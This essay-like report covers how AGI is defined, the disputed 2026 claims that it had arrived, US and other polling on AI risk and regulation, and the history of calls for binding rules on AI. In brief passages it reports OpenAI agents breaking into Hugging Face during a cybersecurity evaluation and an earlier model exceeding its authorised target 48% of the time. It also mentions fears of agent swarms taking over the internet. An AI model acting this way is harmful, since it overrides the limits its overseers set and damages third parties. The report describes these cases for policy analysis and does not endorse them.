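# Public concern about artificial general intelligence and the case for binding rules on creating it

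## What is artificial general intelligence, and what makes a rule binding?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started their companies to develop it. Many people outside those companies want the law to determine whether anyone may make such systems, and on what terms. Much of the argument depends on words that people use in different ways, and "AGI" is probably the one whose meaning varies most.

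### How developers make a learning machine

Programmers write the instructions that make up an ordinary computer program, but nobody writes a modern AI system that way. Its developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. For data, they gather a large share of all the good text in existence, along with libraries of images, sound and video. A model that handles several of these kinds of input or output is called multimodal.

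During training, the network receives a stretch of text and produces probabilities for what comes next. A score measures how far off it was. An algorithm works out which small changes to the weights would have improved the score, makes those changes, and moves on to the next stretch. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a useful model.

Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check grades the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded responses more likely. This stage turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems.

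Aguirre estimates that training models such as GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a quantity known as training compute. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to do that many. Some laws and proposals set thresholds at a figure of this kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable now.

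Developers choose the data and the score, but not the abilities that result. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and it developed skills that its trainers had neither planned nor predicted. Aguirre's explanation is that the training text contains the products of many different tasks, so a network can predict it well only by learning something about how to do them. Developers therefore find out what they have made largely by testing it afterwards.

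### Two definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the current AI companies. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper that touched on military technology, to describe systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. People have since used it for many kinds of very capable software.

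*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", the best-known attempt to clarify what AGI means. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that AGI should not be defined by a single threshold. Their scheme separately rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do at that level.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems rated there in 2023 |
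|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) |

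A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the level that fits most earlier uses of the term. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level below, at Emerging. They admitted that they had not settled which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, so the scheme provides terms for discussing AGI more than a way to test for it.

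*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system counts as AGI once it equals or beats a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its test covers ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

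GPT-5's total score combines very uneven results. It had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what it learns. Developers compensate by feeding the model very long stretches of text each time, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a contortion that hides the weakness and fails on work lasting days or weeks. They warn that the total score can also hide this weakness, since a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia.

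Both definitions leave out physical skill and are based on what a system can do, not how it does it. But the DeepMind scheme requires a given level of performance on *most* tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten abilities. A highly capable system with no lasting memory clearly fails the stricter definition. Whether it meets the looser one depends on how much weight the tester gives to learning, which nobody has settled.

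Other definitions are stricter or looser. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which Morris and colleagues match to their Exceptional level. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level on essentially all mental tasks. He concedes that no human has that kind of intelligence, and others might well call it superintelligence. By contrast, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already counted as AGI because generality was what mattered.

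There is also a less prominent disagreement about whether AGI must be autonomous, which matters to anyone worried about machines that act on their own. OpenAI's charter and Aguirre include autonomy in their definitions. Morris and colleagues treat it separately, arguing that people can build a very capable system and still choose to run it as a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out of their ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, points out that the Hendrycks definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it at every step.

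Definitions of superintelligence also differ, though less. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every human on a wide range of tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues as *greatly* exceeding humans in virtually all domains. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some dangerous kinds of AI, such as one able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid, could arrive before AGI does. A rule triggered only by the arrival of AGI would not cover those earlier systems.

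### Has it arrived?

In September 2026 some prominent people announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". The company did not officially declare that it had built AGI, according to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026). Brockman went further in an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI "has arrived". A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had given a definition or a test.

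As evidence, people cited a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and then reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and humans can solve all of them. It then ran Astra twice, each time with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next.

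ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model has written for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $7,000 less. In that second setting, at maximum reasoning effort, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

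OpenAI advertised the higher figure, and a misleading comparison spread with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that news coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump for one generation.

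Which score to use depends on what you want to know. OpenAI had criticised the standard set-up in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game on which no frontier model had got past level one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already recommended testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward result that the same model becomes more or less "intelligent" depending on the software around it. For a regulator, the whole system seems the better thing to test. According to TNW, any developer can switch on the documented features behind the 99.9%, so the lower score understates what available systems can already do.

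ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI on the basis of either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect result would not prove that. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the world mostly lacks. ARC Prize also thinks that a real AGI should manage the games under the Standard conditions, which Astra did not. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open the possibility that better tests could change his mind.

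In November, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and called it "almost" AGI. His standard, set out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs, which involve other work too.

After an Anthropic researcher announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Elon Musk went further and declared that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that there is still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports.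 LeCun also complained about clumsy robots, but that objection is irrelevant under DeepMind's and Hendrycks's definitions, which don't count physical skill. His point about 20 hours of practice is directly relevant to ARC Prize's definition, which centers on learning as *efficiently* as a human. Musk offered no definition to test, and one mathematical result, even a correct one, shows depth in one field rather than breadth.

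AGI has existed since 2023 under a loose enough definition, but nobody has shown that it exists under the strict ones. GPT-5's score of 57% is more than a year old and doesn't establish how Astra or Fable 5.2 would score.

### Creating, releasing, using

People who say they want AI regulated may have quite different rules in mind. A rule on *creation* restricts making the system. Aguirre, for example, proposes that governments cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and also cap the computation used to run it. A rule on *release* lets a company build what it likes but sets conditions on who may have it and when. OpenAI voluntarily limited a release in this way when it offered Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A rule on *use* leaves the system on the market but forbids people from doing particular things with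 it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans software that reads emotions in settings such as schools. Baum and Villasenor (2023) criticised this ban in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* while the act was still a bill.

Morris and colleagues define an AGI by what it can do, whether or not it is released, so a rule on release could keep an AGI from the public but could not prevent its creation. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the testing organisation METR reported the following month. A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would not cover such an event. OpenAI has since built an evaluation to detect this behaviour. It reports that Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that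 Astra never did.

### Promises, accords and laws

In this report, a rule is binding if it is in a law or treaty, developers must obey it, and a public authority can enforce it. Many official-looking documents do not meet these conditions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a company promise. It sorts models by how dangerous they are and commits the company to precautions for each grade, but Anthropic can rewrite it. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is a law against employment discrimination, so an employer who discriminates with the help of software can end up in court like any other.

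Contracts fall in between. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because the iPhone can earn that much without being intelligent. The two companies can hold each other to such a clause, but the public has no say in it.

How strongly a rule binds is separate from which stage of AI it governs. Title VII is binding, but it applies to AI only through what an employer does with it. Anthropic's policy, which is not binding, extends to development. People who call for binding rules on creating AGI want a law that applies before AGI exists, and whoever drafts it will have to define "AGI" or find a measurable substitute.

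## How worried is the public, and what does it want done?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly and want the government to regulate it. Polls by universities, media organizations, commercial firms and campaign groups repeatedly found this in 2026. But very few people want AI stopped altogether, and hardly any rank it among the issues they care about most. The shares who fear extinction or would forbid companies to build superintelligence are much harder to estimate, because they change by tens of percentage points with the wording of the question.

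### What people are worried about

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of the US adults interviewed thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the members are more likely to resemble the country than people who volunteer for surveys.

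It was an unusual month to ask, because heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and the news was full of warnings about rogue AI agents. But people were already pessimistic in the spring. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative effect and 32% an equal mix.

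Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, while 34% expected more good. The answers had hardly changed since March, so the September news probably doesn't explain much of the pessimism.

People worry more about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ordering in a CBS and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to hurt people, but even more worried about people using the models to hurt others.

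An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October asked how risky the growth of AI was in several respects. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of ABC's report, gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each outcome:

- hacking of secure computer systems, 73%
- the loss of many jobs, 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62%
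- greater economic inequality, 54%
- human extinction, 33%

The same people split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, but 57% called it bad for society. Medical research is the main exception to the general pessimism. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, while only 19% expected it to help the economy.

Someone who mainly fears hackers and layoffs might be satisfied with rules on the release or use of AGI. The case for restricting its *creation* depends much more on the fear that a system will escape control, which is widespread but isn't most people's main worry.

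### The trend since 2018

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports one of the first large surveys on the subject, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted among 2,000 US adults in June 2018. Of those surveyed, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought that robots and AI needed careful management.

Support for caution has hardly changed since then. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, about eight in ten voters favoured careful development. Enthusiasm has declined, however. The share of adults who say the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when the sample was 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

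Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% to 27%.

Fear of catastrophe seems to have changed least. In May 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In August 2025, 67% told Ipsos that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future. The polls worded their questions differently, so differences of a few points mean little, but the share stayed in the sixties over three years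 in which AI improved enormously.

### How the wording changes the result

That October figure of 62% is much higher than the 33% who told ABC/Post/Ipsos in the same month that extinction was a "high risk", but the two questions set very different thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty can agree that AI *could* get out of control and still deny that the risk is high. Losing control of AI is also a broader outcome than extinction, and Reuters/Ipsos reported on voters while ABC reported on adults.

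Other polls have used different thresholds. In a September poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

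| Poll | What the respondent accepts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Being very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Poll covered by The Express Tribune, September 2026 | A moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
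| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | A "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

Campaigners can truthfully quote 73% and sceptics 27%. The polls probably show that a large majority of Americans consider an AI catastrophe possible, and that between a quarter and a third, still tens of millions of people, consider it a serious prospect. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, only 38% were *very* concerned, which is close to ABC's figure.

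Survey questions can also suggest the idea of extinction to respondents. YouGov once redesigned its own question to avoid making people take the danger for granted, and to avoid priming them with earlier questions about pausing AI. The new version first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked only those who had not called it impossible how concerned they were. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.

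AI looks less dominant as a concern when compared with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 55%, followed by climate change at 34% (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### Regulate, slow down or stop?

Surveys consistently find that most people want more regulation of AI in general. In the Annenberg survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% thought it had done too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less.

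Most respondents in two polls favoured AI safety rules even when the question mentioned slower development, a drawback that could have made the rules harder to support. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% would not.

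People who already think AI is moving too fast can accept slower development fairly easily. Neither question mentioned a more expensive product, a lost job or a delayed medicine. The Gallup question also included the option of maintaining rules without specifying any, and Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people wanted.

Support for stopping AI depends on which alternatives a poll offers. CBS found that people wanted AI development slowed down, but very few wanted it stopped completely, because most thought the US needed AI to compete and expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Yet the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

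Quinnipiac's question helps to explain the difference, because it offered four choices at once. According to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% chose slowing down, 14% chose the current pace and 5% chose speeding up. A pollster who asks only whether people support a pause will count both the 30% and many of the 47%, who would prefer something milder. A question about stopping AI "completely" will put off people who would accept a temporary stop. So CBS and the Future of Life Institute may well have been measuring much the same opinion.

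The length of a pause also depends on the condition for ending it. A pause "until their safety can be evaluated" could mean a few months of testing, while one "until safety is proven" could last forever, since a developer may never be able to prove that a system more capable than any human is safe. The results don't show which kind of pause respondents had in mind.

Most Americans also want the US to lead in AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to compete with China on AI, and in Gallup's, 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Some of Quinnipiac's 69% must also want to slow down or stop, because 77% of its respondents chose one of those options. They may expect China to slow down too, think the US is far enough ahead to slow down, or not have considered the two goals together. Competition was a lower priority than safety in AP-NORC's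 poll, where about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

### Who should make the rules?

Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and just 3% had a lot. In the Gallup survey, only 16% would let each company write its own rules, while 54% wanted the US government to write them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some evidently wanted both.

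In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do so and 37% wanted each company to. Navigator Research likewise found that Americans most trusted experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 got very different results. Voters divided almost evenly between the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. The industry came first, but the other three answers split the support for government, which totaled 61%. Independent experts were not among the leading answers Fox reported.

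Trust in politicians to handle AI is also low, so a person can want a binding law but have little faith in those who might pass it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

### Polls from campaign groups

Many of the most striking numbers come from organisations that want a particular result, such as the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, which both campaign for AI safety rules. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked US voters to choose between policy options. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever they were offered, and the least popular proposal was preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

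In September, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with the proposal, Common Dreams reported. The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that can both surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut it down, so supporting the ban is not quite the same as opposing all AI that can surpass human cognition.

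The figures can still be accurate. Campaigners and neutral pollsters tend to get similar results when they ask about the same thing. For example, Navigator Research, which also publishes guidance on political messaging, found that 66% wanted more regulation, while Annenberg, a university centre, found that 65% said there was "too little".

Neutral pollsters seldom ask about creating AGI. Annenberg, Gallup and AP-NORC asked about regulation, rules and priorities, and a law on release or use could satisfy all of these. Questions about forbidding companies to build something come disproportionately from people who want it forbidden. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) provides some further support for a majority against building superintelligence. It reported a study in late October in which over half of US voters opposed companies doing so. That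 is well short of the 80% who want safety rules kept, and I expect the gap to persist in any well-worded poll.

### Party, age and country

Majorities in both parties want more regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. AP-NORC found a similar gap on the pace of AI, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans described as "too quickly". ABC/Post/Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

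Annenberg describes AI regulation as unusually unpolarised, and it is less polarised than other subjects. The center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. That gap is still large. People agree across party lines about the problem, but they divide by party when a question names a politician.

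Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In tables from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of people aged 18 to 29 expect it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The AP's story on its own poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, reports the same age pattern in views on the speed of development.

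In Russia, by contrast, older people are more worried than younger people. The polling firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% answered "definitely justified" and 41% "rather justified", a total of 59%, while 31% called the fears exaggerated. Among people under 30, 49% thought the fears were justified, compared with 68% of those over 60.

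The Russian total is close to the 62% that Reuters/Ipsos found among US voters, so fear of losing control isn't unique to Americans. The age difference is harder to interpret because Annenberg asked about AI's overall effect on the country, which young Americans may take to mean mainly jobs, while the Russian question was only about control.

### Researchers and the public

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, an online security publication, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. They are only a rough guide to what researchers think, because the survey was done online and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points.

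The researchers were much more hopeful than the public. Of them, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad. The Annenberg figures for the public were 17% and 42%, although that question was about the US over ten years. Nearly 40% of the researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, about half the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted to slow down or stop.

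The two groups were closer on the danger itself. Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. When asked whether such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% of respondents said this was very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% not at all plausible. Like the American public, most also saw the main risks in how people would use AI. The two groups seem to differ less in their fear of catastrophe than in the benefits they expect from AI.

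### Do people have settled views on this?

One objection to all these surveys is that hardly anyone thinks about AGI before a pollster asks about it. Respondents with no opinion often form one on the spot, and the wording of the question then strongly influences their answer.

In a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). A majority also thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, so at least a tenth of respondents must have held both beliefs. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since a system less intelligent than humans could still help somebody start a nuclear war, but probably few respondents had reasoned it out that way.

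In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI that high. Jain calls public opinion on AI "a curious phenomenon" because many voters expect outcomes this severe, yet almost none seem very concerned. People who had fully absorbed the belief that AI would probably kill everyone would presumably rank it above grocery prices.

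Still, the basic attitudes look too stable to be random. Pollsters using different samples and wording keep finding that about two-thirds of respondents support more regulation, and Quinnipiac got nearly the same result when it asked its question on harm six months apart. People also raise concerns without being given a list to choose from. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports widespread concern alongside an appreciation of AI's potential, based on spoken answers to open questions recorded from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April.

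Support for rules also does not seem to come simply from ignorance of the technology. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less negative about AI than people who never used it (34% against 46%) and far less likely to be unsure (5% against 23%). Yet Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users wanted more regulation, and the Future of Life Institute found that support rose with knowledge.

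Pollsters can also brief people before asking for their views. In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) described AI's benefits to respondents and then the concerns about it, including attacks on energy grids and military systems. It also told them that some of the dangers were long-term or hypothetical. A briefing gives people information to reason from, but whoever writes it has some influence over their answers.

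The objection therefore applies more strongly to some results than others. Public support for regulating AI, even if that slows progress, is probably real and fairly durable. Support for a ban on creating superintelligence is much less certain, because few people have had reason to consider what the ban would cover, how long it would last or what they would give up for it.

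## Who has called for binding rules?

Decades before anyone asked for laws on AI, scientists warned that machines might outthink people. The first prominent demands for regulation came in the 2010s, and the best-known call for an outright ban came in October 2025. By September 2026 the head of a leading AI company was asking governments to help slow down his own industry. Several of these appeals don't ask for a law, though people tend to group them all as calls to "regulate AI".

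### Early warnings

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not propose a law to prevent this.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good's paper is behind much of today's alarm, but he wanted somebody to build such a machine soon because he believed that human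 survival depended on it.

Elon Musk was among the first prominent people to ask for regulation. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". In July 2017, by which time he had helped found OpenAI, he told a meeting of US state governors that regulators had to be "proactive" about AI, since by the time they reacted it would be too late. He wanted the government to find out what companies were doing before it wrote rules.

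### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" only if the labs did not pause quickly, but they also asked for lasting rules on matters such as auditing and liability. No leading lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

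Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objected for nearly the opposite reason. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that nobody could have put the extra time to good use, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. He compares slowing down then to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

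In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, both signed. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, though none of the three had signed the March letter. The statement contains no request to stop, slow down or legislate, which is probably why so many rivals could agree on it.

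The appeals of 2025 were more demanding. In September that year, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is something that no one may build an AI to do, or let an AI do, whatever the benefits. The French Center for AI Safety helped organise the call, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations. The signatories wanted an international agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms", so they were asking for binding rules, but they left the choice of red lines to governments.

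A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, but no head of a leading AI company did. In two and a half years the institute had gone from calling for a six-month pause that companies could adopt themselves to calling for a ban with no end date. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

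### The companies' turn

Company leaders had signed general warnings before, but in 2026 they began to ask for specific limits. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish information about their safety practices. The Decoder lists three such bills that Anthropic backed, in California, New York and Illinois. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He also thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

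In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman, who had long favoured rapid development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Early signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison,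 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. Nolan (2026) describes these in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as tools for use if a slowdown becomes necessary. In the letter, the employees did not ask for a slowdown or a law, but some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

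Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown at once. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps, each with a different legal status:

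- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
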